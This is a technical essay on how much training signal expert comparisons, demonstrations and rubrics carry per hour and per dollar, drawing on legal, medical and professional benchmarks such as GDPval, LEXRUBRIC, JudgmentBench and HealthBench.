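If experts err independently 16% of the time, the majority verdict of three experts is wrong 7% of the time. Their three votes on one pair provide 0.71 bits of information, while judging three different pairs in the same time would provide 1.09 bits. Repeated votes therefore make more sense for a test set, where each verdict has to be right, than for training data, unless the extra votes come from cheaper annotators.

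Comparisons that share answers lose a smaller share of their information to overlap when the judge makes errors. Three answers have only six possible orders, which is why a ranking of three book summaries held at most $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits rather than 3. For a perfect judge, the overlap loses 14% of the information. For a judge who errs independently on 16% of comparisons, the three overlapping comparisons carry 1.03 bits about the order and three unrelated ones carry 1.09, a loss of about 5%. The loss is smaller because some of the overlap helps correct errors.

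The overlap can also reveal errors. If the lawyer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one choice is wrong. If errors are independent and occur at rate $e$, a fraction $e(1-e)$ of all sets of three will contain such a circle, or about 13% at an error rate of 16%. A developer could spread the three comparisons across several days and count the circles to estimate a single lawyer's error rate without a second expert. But the lawyer would have to reread the answers each time, which would use up the time that overlapping comparisons normally save.

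Many bad labels can have little effect on a ranking if it is based on enough comparisons. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) simulated the ranking of items from noisy pairwise verdicts, a method schools use to grade essays. With moderate noise, replacing 30% of the verdicts with random ones barely changed the ranking. Replacing 30% of WebGPT's labels in the same way would cut the information per label from 0.36 bits to 0.17. A developer with only 100 hours of a lawyer's time is unlikely to have enough extra comparisons to make up for that loss.

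### Close pairs and clear pairs

People make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, so a constant error rate is a convenient but unrealistic assumption. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models the probability of a correct verdict as $\sigma(\beta |d|)$, where $d$ is the gap between the two answers' hidden scores and $\beta$ is the annotator's ability. Close pairs therefore produce poor labels under this model, although statisticians who plan experiments often recommend them.

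Their recommendation is based on Fisher information, which measures how precisely one can estimate an unknown number from an observation. In the Bradley-Terry model, one verdict provides Fisher information of $p(1-p)$ about the gap $d$, where $p = \sigma(d)$. This is highest when $p$ is one half. After $N$ verdicts on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly $1/\sqrt{N p(1-p)}$. The table sets $\beta$ to 1.

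| Gap in hidden score | Chance of picking the better answer | Bits about which answer is better | Fisher information about the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.94 | 0.007 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions because one concerns how close two reviews are in quality and the other concerns which is better. If 100 lawyers split 52 to 48 over two reviews, the reviews are close in quality, and a reward model should give them similar scores. But each lawyer's verdict gives almost no information about which review is better. If lawyers favour the better one 55% of the time, identifying it with 95% confidence would take about 270 verdicts, or 45 hours at ten minutes each, and the answer would matter little because the reviews are so close.

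At the other extreme, the lawyer's verdict that a sound review beats a nonsensical one is almost certainly right, but the developer could have predicted it. The column of bits is calculated as if either answer could have won, which is rarely true when one is much better than the other. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

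A reward model learns from many different pairs at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes its training as logistic regression on score differences, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Shen and colleagues use this to extend the formula $p(1-p)$. They represent each answer by a list of numbers, called features, from the reward model, and multiply $p(1-p)$ by the squared difference between the two answers' features. Two nearly identical answers provide almost no information, no matter how uncertain the verdict is. The most informative pairs differ in content but only moderately in quality. They tested eight ways of choosing pairs on two datasets with three language models, and two methods from classical experimental design gave the strongest and most stable results.

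For a developer, the most useful pairs are those the lawyer can judge easily but the reward model can't. One answer might be long and polished but miss the cap on the indemnity, while the other is blunt but catches it. The lawyer is unlikely to err, and the reward model couldn't have predicted the choice. Choosing pairs only by the model's uncertainty is riskier because some of them will be hard for the lawyer too. In simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues, choosing by uncertainty produced the best rankings at low and moderate noise, but another rule did better when the noise was highest.

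Expertise helps because it makes more pairs clear. If a specialist's $\beta$ is twice a generalist's, the specialist is as accurate on a pair with a gap of 1 as the generalist is on a pair with a gap of 2, which is 88%. The specialist's label on the pair with a gap of 1 then carries 0.47 bits, compared with 0.16 for the generalist's. Comparing answers to different questions would also produce larger gaps on average, and Shen and colleagues found that it made labeling more efficient. But a lawyer comparing answers about different contracts would have to read two contracts for each comparison.

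### The code length of a demonstration

A demonstration contains no verdict, so its information needs a different measure. Its code length is the number of bits that a program would need to store the answer if it could use the model's own predictions:

$$L(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log_2 \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the SFT loss for that answer, in bits. A token adds 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 10 bits if the probability was about one in a thousand. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that the loss on language model training data is usually about 1 bit per token. The total loss over the first pass through a dataset is an upper limit on how much information a model must store to memorize it.

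At that rate, the lawyer's hundred-word answer about the indemnification clause contains about 130 bits. That is as much information as 360 labels of WebGPT's quality, which would take 60 hours to collect.

However, many of those bits concern wording. If the model predicted "offers limited protection", the phrase "barely protects you" takes many bits to encode even though the advice is the same. The point about legal fees also takes many bits if the model would have missed it, and SFT trains the model on both in the same way. *bits per sample* gives an extreme example with the unfinished sentence "Bob's favorite color is". No model can learn to predict the next word in general, but training still adjusts the model towards whichever colour follows. As a model learns more law, it predicts legal content better, but arbitrary wording remains hard to predict, so the useful share of the bits probably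 falls.

Mistakes also distort the measure. If the lawyer wrongly writes that the vendor's cap doesn't cover the indemnity, a capable model that has read the clause will assign that statement a very low probability, so the error adds to the code length.

Even useful tokens can duplicate one another's information. Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, studied a method in which a small model writes answers and a teacher model provides a training signal at every token. They trained the small model on only the first part of each of 64 answers to one mathematics question. Extending that part beyond 1,024 tokens brought little further gain on two mathematics tests, although the answers could run to 7,168 tokens.

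The later tokens did contain something to learn. When Yao and colleagues trained a small model on a single block of 1,024 tokens, the gap between it and its teacher shrank by about 92% on that block and by 46.5% to 70.4% on blocks left out of training. They conclude that counts of supervised tokens can greatly overstate the reusable signal. Their experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and no human demonstrations, so the percentages may not hold for a lawyer's prose. But a contract review ten times as long probably teaches much less than ten times as much.

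### Learning with thirteen parameters

Limiting how much a model can store during training can show how much information it needs. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional parameters. Thinking Machines compared LoRA with training all parameters. In SFT, small LoRA add-ons kept up at first and then fell behind, which suggests they had run out of capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even the smallest standard add-on, with 3 million parameters, matched full training of an 8-billion-parameter model.

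Thinking Machines had expected this from the amount of information in the rewards. The training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, and each attempt was scored only as right or wrong. The rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, far less than the add-on could hold.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the add-on much further by sharing a few trained numbers across all the model's layers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's 7,500 school mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning, which rewarded final answers that matched the key, or SFT, in which the model imitated worked solutions.

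| Parameters trained | Score after reinforcement learning | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to perform as well. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and mainly had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. Consistent with this, Vergara-Browne and colleagues had earlier found that a 545-byte program could greatly improve another model's score on the same test.

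One explanation for the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is how well each separates signal from noise. With $k$ attempts at a problem, the rewards provide at most $k$ bits, but all of them concern success. Over many attempts, habits that lead to correct answers keep earning rewards, while the effects of irrelevant differences cancel out. A demonstration doesn't mark which parts matter, so SFT has to store both its useful steps and its incidental wording.

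The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. Elsewhere, Morris and colleagues list the untrained model's GSM8K score as 88.2%, a figure taken from another study. Against that baseline, reinforcement learning with 13 parameters gained only about three points, and both SFT scores would be below it. Results on harder tests are more reassuring. Training 196 parameters raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 53.2%, close to the 55.2% from training all the parameters.

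Other models may not respond as well. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and the Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The SFT runs also used solutions that the model hadn't written, so the runs being compared differ in the source of the text as well as the training method. Morris and colleagues caution that they tested only mathematics.

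For someone who pays experts, the larger problem is that the rewards came from an answer key. Three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts each require 90,000 verdicts. The key supplies them for free, but a lawyer who needed ten minutes for each would take 15,000 hours. The experiment shows that a model can learn from very few relevant bits, but those bits are still expensive when a person has to provide them one at a time.

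### Paying for a rubric once

A rubric avoids this problem because the expert writes the information down once and a model grader applies it many times. The six criteria for the indemnification clause contain about 50 words. If they are roughly as predictable as ordinary training text, they hold some 70 or 80 bits, fewer than the demonstration. But the grader's verdicts depend on what a criterion means, so rephrasing it should change few of them. Most of the irrelevant wording therefore never reaches the model being trained.

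With 16 attempts per round and six criteria, the grader produces 96 verdicts per round, or 9,600 over 100 rounds. These verdicts add nothing to the lawyer's knowledge in the rubric, because the data-processing inequality limits them just as it limits expanded seed data. They are still useful because the model can learn from them which of its own answers meet the lawyer's standard, which it didn't know beforehand, even though the lawyer never saw those answers. Because the criteria are weighted, the six verdicts can produce 22 different scores, so the reward for one attempt can give the model up to 4.5 bits, more than a plain pass or fail could.

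Grader errors reduce the information an item carries. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but consistent ones don't. If the grader always accepts a mention of court fees as covering "legal fees and settlements", the model will learn to mention only court fees.

### Bits about the model's own mistakes

Reinforcement learning looks very inefficient when measured in bits per token, because the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives one number. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues along these lines. A July 2026 essay, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, replies that this count treats all bits as equal. Most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with the task, while a reward concerns only the task. The essay calls itself speculative, but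 it offers one useful piece of evidence. It reports that SFT on a model's own successful answers improves the model less than reinforcement learning does, even though SFT provides a signal at every token.

The argument works only for a model that is already close to doing the task. *bits per sample* compares two ways to teach a question with one correct answer, which the model gives with probability $p$. Showing the model the answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits, while telling it whether its own attempt was right provides $H(p)$ bits on average. At a success rate of one in a thousand, showing the answer provides about 10 bits and grading the attempt provides about 0.01. At one in two, both provide 1 bit. A contract review can be written correctly in many ways, so the first figure for the lawyer's demonstration would also include information about irrelevant wording.

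The same calculation applies to each line of a rubric. If all the model's answers already include the point that the clause gives little protection, the model learns nothing from the lawyer's criterion for that point, because the verdict is always the same. If one answer in five includes legal fees, each verdict on that criterion provides 0.72 bits of information about a mistake the model currently makes. The lawyer could therefore read a handful of the model's answers first and write criteria for the points that only some of them include.

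Demonstrations can similarly become more relevant if the lawyer corrects the model's draft instead of writing a fresh answer, because most of the surprising words will then fix an error or add something missing. The stepwise rewrites by CH-Wang and colleagues used this approach, with a model making the changes. Correction also works better than a rubric criterion for a point the model never makes, because the lawyer can add the missing sentence, whereas every attempt would fail the criterion.

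## How long expert items take and what they cost

To convert information per item into signal per hour, a developer also needs to know how long each item takes. Published times, most of which come from benchmarks, range from about two minutes to more than two working days, mainly because the tasks differ so much in length.

### A working day per task

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the longest tasks. OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other deliverable that the professional made in response. OpenAI uses the tasks as a benchmark, but a developer could train on the deliverables as demonstrations. Other experts compared the deliverables with models' attempts, so *GDPval* gives times for both demonstrations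 and comparisons.

The paper puts the average task at seven hours of expert work. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, its cost analysis gives an average of 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours), worth $361 at median US wages. A separate table gives a mean of 9.49 hours and a median of five for the same tasks, so seven hours is only a rough figure. A few very long tasks raise the averages, including one of 605 hours in the full set. The professionals reported these times themselves, and reviewers corrected errors. The times cover the work as done on the job and exclude the hours the professionals spent turning it into a test item and revising it.

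Review took additional time. A model first screened each submission for problems such as missing files. A generalist then checked that it met the project's requirements, and someone from the same occupation checked that it was realistic and that a colleague could complete it. A third reviewer worked with the author until the task was good enough. Each task went through at least three human reviews and five on average, or about 6,600 reviews in all.

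For the comparisons, experts read the request and the files, then ranked two or more deliverables without being told who or what had made them. Style sometimes revealed the source, and Grok's deliverables occasionally identified it by name. A comparison took over an hour on average. When an expert graded a task for the first time, the average in the software logs was 109 minutes, or $86 of the expert's time. Later gradings of the same task were presumably quicker because the expert had already read the files.

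By these figures, a comparison is 3.7 times as fast as a demonstration. This speed advantage is larger than the one contractors had with book passages or web research, but the ratio compares logged minutes with self-reported ones.

Each verdict still carries little information. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a clear choice as half an agreement. The simple formula for independent errors then gives an error rate of about 18% and 0.33 bits per comparison. At 109 minutes each, that is 0.18 bits an hour, compared with 2.2 for WebGPT's labelers. When other experts re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's version in 23% of their ratings. The graders also wrote detailed reasons for their choices but, as with WebGPT, ordinary training on comparisons would not use them.

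OpenAI collected nine expert comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 per model over the 220 tasks. Because that many comparisons are expensive, it trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less than they agreed with each other. The grader was less reliable on the output of OpenAI's stronger models, and OpenAI excluded 12 tasks that it couldn't grade well. OpenAI still recommends using human experts.

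### When a model writes the first draft

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time an expert saves by trying a model first. The expert reviews the model's deliverable and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ the expert's review time, $H$ the time to do the task unaided, and $w$ the probability that the model's deliverable beats the human one. $M$ is small, so trying the model saves time when $w$ is greater than about $R/H$, or 27% with the averages above. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, which made the expert 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time and slowed the expert down.

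A developer who wants training data can't count on the same saving. The expert saves time on tasks that the model already does well, where another demonstration would teach it least. If the developer wants demonstrations only for tasks that the model fails, the expert has to review $1/(1-w)$ drafts to find each one, so a useful demonstration takes

$$H + \frac{R}{1-w}$$

With GPT-5's win rate, this comes to 583 minutes, or nearly ten hours. If a newer model won 80% of the time, it would be almost 16 hours. The reviews can still yield usable comparisons if the expert reads two drafts each time and records which is better.

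### The price of a legal rubric

Two Chinese legal benchmarks report costs for work closer to the lawyer's. For *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) selected 622 questions from more than 50,000 real requests for legal advice and had experts write another 250 bar-exam-style questions. For each question, experts wrote a reference answer and then a rubric with criteria worth −10 to 10 points. Three experts worked on every question in separate rounds. All were legal practitioners or doctoral students who had passed the national legal qualification examination, and each earned $44.10 to $73.50 per question, depending on difficulty. The total was about $154,000.

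| Unit | Number | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's round on one question | 2,616 | $59 |
| Question annotated | 872 | $177 |
| Question released | 649 | $237 |
| Criterion released | 12,337 | $12.50 |

These averages include the reference answers, so $237 paid for both a demonstration and a rubric for the same question. The last figure is slightly too low for newly written criteria, because 40 of the questions kept rubrics from another benchmark. The cost per criterion also depends on rubric length. The advice questions averaged 22.4 criteria and the examination questions 9.9, so if both kinds of question cost the same to annotate, a criterion for an examination question would cost more than twice as much as one for an advice question.

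The cost per released question is a third higher than the cost per annotated one because Chen, Li and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the annotated questions. They had three Qwen3 models of different sizes answer each question and scored the answers with its rubric. If a smaller model clearly beat a larger one, or the scores hardly differed, they looked for faults in the rubric and had experts confirm any repairs. They dropped questions whose rubrics still couldn't separate stronger answers from weaker ones.

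Some of this loss would also occur in training, since a model learns nothing from a rubric if all its answers get the same score. A developer could avoid part of the waste by checking whether the model's answers to a question differ in substance before paying a lawyer to write the rubric.

The second project, *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports hours as well as money. Its 850 questions come from court judgments, consultation records and law firms' cases. One expert drafted the scenario and reference answer, a second reviewed them blind, and senior experts settled any disputes. The work averaged three hours per question, or about 2,550 hours in total. The description of those three hours mentions only the questions, the reference answers and their validation, so writing the benchmark's roughly 12,500 rubric criteria may have taken extra time.

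Shi and colleagues put the labour cost at more than 100 yuan (about $14 at seven yuan to the dollar) per question. Their experts had similar qualifications to those in the other project, which paid $177 per question. The actual gap may be smaller, since 100 yuan is a lower limit and may not cover the rubrics. But if 100 yuan paid for three hours of work, the experts earned about $5 an hour.

Payments are therefore a poor guide to time. In another example, Chen, Li and colleagues paid experts about $1.50 per question to score six models' answers. The rubrics averaged 19 criteria, so each question required about 114 verdicts. Even at five seconds per verdict, the work would take nearly ten minutes and pay about $9 an hour.

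### Physicians as editors

Medical figures show how much time experts save when they start from an existing rubric. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 80 HealthBench conversations to Japanese healthcare. Some changes were simple, such as replacing Brazil's emergency numbers with 119, while others depended on Japanese guidelines or on which drugs are sold in Japan. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes and cited its sources. For each criterion, a specialist then accepted the draft, kept a plain translation, wrote a new version or deleted it. Two other physicians reviewed the result and, in the same session, judged whether a model's answer met each criterion.

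The budget allowed 60 minutes of physician time per case, with 30 for the specialist and 15 for each reviewer. The total was about 80 hours and 860,000 yen, or roughly 11,000 yen per case. The final benchmark has 79 cases and 1,022 criteria, so the budget works out to 4.7 minutes and about 840 yen ($5.60 at 150 yen to the dollar) per criterion.

Writing a rubric from scratch would take longer. The specialists accepted the model's draft for 80.7% of the criteria and wrote 4.4% themselves, and HealthBench's physicians had already decided what to check and how many points to give. For *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended research tasks, people wrote and reviewed all 2,593 criteria, because someone who only checks a model's draft may be too easily guided by it. Its rubrics average 26 criteria per task, so one of that length would cost about $325 at the legal benchmark's $12.50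 per criterion.

The Japanese project also allows a rough estimate of review time. Of the 1,020 criteria that both reviewers checked, 65 were flagged by at least one of them. The project planned 40 hours for review, which is about 37 minutes per flagged criterion, compared with just over two minutes for a specialist to prepare a criterion. The true review time per flagged criterion is lower because the reviewers spent part of those 40 hours grading answers.

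For training data, the developer might get more from extra criteria than from that much review, but a single bad criterion can be dangerous. One HealthBench criterion deducted eight points from an answer for explaining what to do while waiting for an ambulance for a patient with severe chest pain. The reviewers caught the mistake, and Hisada and colleagues changed the penalty to a reward. A model trained on the original criterion would have learned to leave that advice out. A cheaper review might cover only the criteria with the largest weights, where a wrong sign does the most harm.

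### The reported figures side by side

The table uses the exchange rates above. A dash means that there is no clear figure.

| Who did the work | Item | Minutes | Pay or estimated cost | Review included | Use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Demonstration, summary of a book passage | 6.5 | – | no | training | Wu and colleagues |
| Contractors | Comparison of two such summaries | 1.8–4.0 | – | no | training | Wu and colleagues |
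| Contractors | Demonstration, web-researched answer | 15 | – | no | training | Nakano and colleagues |
| Contractors | Comparison of two such answers | 10 | – | no | training | Nakano and colleagues |
| Practising lawyers | Comparison of two legal answers | 1.9 | – | no | benchmark | *JudgmentBench* |
| Clinicians | Rubric for a consultation note | 17.7 | $29.50, at an assumed $100 an hour | – | product testing | Shah and colleagues |
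| Physicians | Medical case with about 30 criteria | 600–1,200 | – | yes | benchmark | Zheng and colleagues |
| Professionals in 44 occupations | Deliverable | 404 | $361, at median wages | no | benchmark | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Professionals in 44 occupations | Comparison of deliverables, first grading | 109 | $86, at median wages | no | benchmark | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Legal practitioners and doctoral students | Reference answer and rubric | – | $132–$221 | yes | benchmark | Chen, Li and colleagues |
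| Legal practitioners and doctoral students | Question and reference answer, perhaps with rubric | 180 | over $14 | yes | benchmark | Shi and colleagues |
| Physicians | Adapted rubric | 60 | $73 | yes | benchmark | Hisada and colleagues |

Software recorded the 109 minutes for comparing deliverables, professionals estimated the 404 minutes for producing them, and the 60 minutes for an adapted rubric come from a plan. People may misremember how long a job took, and plans tend to leave out overruns.

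The figures leave out some work. One of the eight Japanese physicians was a co-author rather than a paid contractor, and the researchers settled the reviewers' disagreements. In the Chinese project, law professors checked a fifth of the cases after the experts had finished, and the three hours apparently don't include this check. At OpenAI, researchers initially read every task to find the most reliable experts. A company without academic partners or staff researchers to spare would have to pay for this work.

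### Expert pay and the price to a laboratory

The same studies imply very different hourly rates. The Japanese physicians' fees come to about 10,750 yen ($72) an hour if the work took as long as planned. Shah and colleagues assumed $100 for clinicians. The OpenAI figures use national median wages for the occupations, which average about $54 an hour for producing deliverables and $47 for comparing them. Patwardhan and colleagues note that these wages probably understate the cost of such experienced people. They say the experts were well paid but give no rates.

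A laboratory that hires experts through a data company pays more than the experts receive, because the price also covers recruitment, management, software and profit. Recruitment alone can take a lot of work. For the OpenAI benchmark, fewer than one in ten applicants contributed tasks to the full set, and every expert had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. If the expert earns $p$ an hour and receives a share $s$ of the price, the laboratory pays $p/s$ an hour. With an illustrative share of 60%, an expert who earns $100 an hour costs the laboratory $167 an hour, and a 17.7-minute rubric costs $49 rather than $29.50.

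If the company charges by the hour, this markup raises the cost of every format by the same proportion and doesn't affect the choice between them. If it charges by the item, the developer has to compare prices per usable item, after rejections. Payment by the item also rewards speed, which is a particular problem for comparisons because hurried work is harder to spot in them than in demonstrations or rubrics. A choice made after skimming two reviews looks the same in the data as a careful one.

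### Items per hour

In the ranges below, short tasks are book passages, web questions, short legal answers, and single medical conversations or notes. Long tasks are professional deliverables, detailed legal questions, and complex medical cases.

| Format | Short tasks, items per hour | Long tasks, items per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 4–9 | 0.1–0.15 |
| Comparison | 6–33 | 0.5–1 |
| Rubric | 1–3.4 | 0.05–0.3 |

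The rates for short demonstrations come from contractors, and a physician or lawyer might be slower or faster. The low end for short rubrics includes review, and the high end for long ones may not include writing the criteria. In 100 hours, the lawyer could produce 10 to 15 long documents, 55 to 100 comparisons of them, or 5 to 33 detailed rubrics with reference answers.

Comparisons are the quickest format in both columns. Rubrics take longer than demonstrations on short tasks, but the two ranges overlap on long ones. Most of the work on a long task is finding the right answer, which the expert has to do for either format. A developer who has paid for a detailed rubric could therefore also ask for the reference answer at little extra cost.

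The number of demonstrations or rubrics an expert can produce in an hour depends more on the length of the task than on which of the two formats is used. A lawyer who reviews single clauses will finish many times as many items as one who reviews whole contracts.

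## Whether rubric scores agree with expert preferences

A lawyer who picks the better of two contract reviews weighs all their strengths and faults together. A rubric replaces that overall judgment with a sum of points. Training on the sum works only if the lawyer would usually choose the review with more points.

Yang and colleagues tested this in *JudgmentBench* by collecting both rubric scores and preferences from one pool of 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. The 30 tasks came from a private benchmark owned by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. In one, the model has to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favour. Legal experts had already written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

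### Answers at three levels of quality

Yang and colleagues needed a standard that favoured neither method, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write every answer from a prompt that set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". They generated 50 answers per task at each level.

For each task, a lawyer received three answers, one from each level, and either scored them all with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The method alternated between tasks, so no lawyer used both on the same task. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

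Yang and colleagues then measured how well each method recovered the intended order. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the answer from the higher level won the comparison or got the higher rubric score. Lawyers had to pick a winner in each comparison, but rubric scores could tie, and a tie counted as half a win. Choosing at random would give a win rate of about 50%.

The rank correlation measures how closely the lawyers' pooled judgments on a task match the intended ranking of the three levels. The levels are ranked by their average rubric scores, or by the scores a Bradley-Terry model infers from the comparisons. A perfect match gives 1, a ranking with two neighbours swapped gives 0.5, and a reversed ranking gives −1. Random rankings average 0.

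| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Mean rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The 95% interval for the gap in win rates runs from 6.7 to 18.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the rank correlation overstates how reliable individual comparisons were. Lawyers favoured the higher level only two times in three, and the ranking was near-perfect because it pooled about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If 17 independent judges are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time.

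Pooling helped much less with the rubrics, where averaging about 17 scores per level put only 57% of pairs in the intended order. Yang and colleagues point out that more scoring can't correct a rubric whose average scores don't follow that order. A developer can make up for unreliable comparisons by buying more of them, but extra hours of scoring with a poor rubric may add almost nothing.

The formula for effective bits roughly estimates the difference per hour. If we treat the win rate as the judge's accuracy, a comparison carries about 0.08 bits and a pair of rubric scores about 0.005. Three scores order three pairs, as three comparisons do, so an hour yields about 2.6 bits from comparisons and 0.06 from scoring. Counting ties as half a win slightly understates the rubrics; if a fifth of the pairs had equal totals, the 0.005 would rise to 0.006. The calculation also leaves out the size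 of the gap between two scores. Most importantly, these bits measure information about which prompt setting produced an answer, which may not be the same as which answer is better.

### The effect of length

The higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so length could have influenced the lawyers' choices. They didn't always pick the longer answer, though, because the higher-level answer would then have won far more often than it did.

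To find out, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same. Claude wrote a new version of the other answer, which was now longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. They interpret the drop with a simple model:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

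Here $L$ is the part of the advantage associated with length, and $Q$ is the rest. Solving the equations gives 13.3 points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage. The estimate of 34% for the rest is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6% to 57%.

The 66% combines bias with any differences in quality. A longer legal answer may be better because it covers more exceptions, and rewriting an answer to reach a word count may change its quality in other ways. If the model is right, lawyers would prefer the excellent answer 57% of the time at equal length, and a comparison would provide only about 0.014 bits. That is still more than a pair of rubric scores provided, but the follow-up didn't include rubric scoring, and the rubrics' result might also change at equal length.

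Some of the speed probably came from skimming. In half the pairs, the answers differed by roughly 600 words or more, which is more than most people read in two minutes. Comparisons had a win rate of 70.8% in the slower half of the evaluations and 64.9% in the faster half. A developer who sets a target of 1.92 minutes may therefore be paying partly for a preference for long answers.

The "excellent" level may also not match what experts consider excellent. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, while the three with three years or less favoured it in 74.6%. These groups are tiny, but the most senior lawyers may not have valued the extra analysis the prompt produced.

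### Why the rubric totals hardly changed

Answers from two different levels got the same number of points on a single positive criterion in about three-quarters of comparisons. When excellent and intermediate answers differed on a criterion, the excellent one got more points 57% of the time. On a rubric with 12 criteria, only about three would separate the two answers, and often at least one of those would favour the lower-level answer.

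This might be a fault in the rubrics, or the answers may have been about equally good on the points that matter, since they all came from the same capable model with the same documents. If an intermediate answer identifies the right legal problems and an excellent one discusses them at greater length, a rubric that lists the problems should give both the same score. Of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, 80% concerned one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness, which leaves analytical depth and judgment with little influence on the total.

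The lawyers' scores weren't arbitrary either. When several lawyers scored the same answer, the reliability of their scores was 0.442, which Yang and colleagues call moderate. So raters can agree fairly well on scores that don't put the answers in the intended order.

Penalties made little difference to the lawyers' rankings, but they mattered when GPT-5.4 did the scoring:

| Level | Average points earned | Average deductions | Total |
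|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The better answers earned more points but also lost more to deductions, perhaps because longer answers contain more to penalize. Without deductions, GPT-5.4's average scores were higher for excellent answers than for intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37% with deductions. A developer could remove the deductions without any more of the lawyer's time, but a training reward without penalties would no longer discourage invented facts.

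Model graders are the more relevant case for training. Yang and colleagues tested eight models, and all of them recovered the order better by comparing answers than by applying rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8's win rate was 89.0% with comparisons and 46.5% with rubrics. Its success with comparisons may also depend on length, so the result doesn't prove it understood legal quality better than the lawyers. But with graders like these, a reward based on rubric totals would have given the model in training little or no reason to write the "excellent" answers.

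The 4.73 minutes don't include writing the rubric, which would be the lawyer's main work in training because a model would do the scoring. The 0.06 bits an hour therefore doesn't measure what an hour of that work yields. Yang and colleagues also didn't train a model with either kind of data. Their results are a good reason to check a rubric's rankings before using them as a reward, but they don't show that an hour of rubric writing produces a worse model than an hour of comparisons.

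### Physicians judging one criterion at a time

Even a good rubric needs graders who apply it consistently. To check consistency on HealthBench, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met the 34 consensus criteria. They gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with the physicians' using macro F1. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians agreed with and the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader matched. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet", so both verdicts count equally. Physicians marked 77% of the cases as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44. GPT-4.1 reached 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 cases, it reached 0.707.

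*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports agreement of 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1. These figures are probably F1 scores rather than the share of matching verdicts, since physicians disagreed on only 22.5% of the cases. Either way, GPT-4.1 matched physicians about as well as they matched one another, so once a physician has written a criterion like those in HealthBench, paying another physician to apply it may add little.

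That conclusion is best supported for the broad criteria that OpenAI tested. About 85% of the criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used were each specific to one conversation, and OpenAI's check didn't cover those. Specific criteria may well be easier to apply, but the 0.709 isn't evidence of that.

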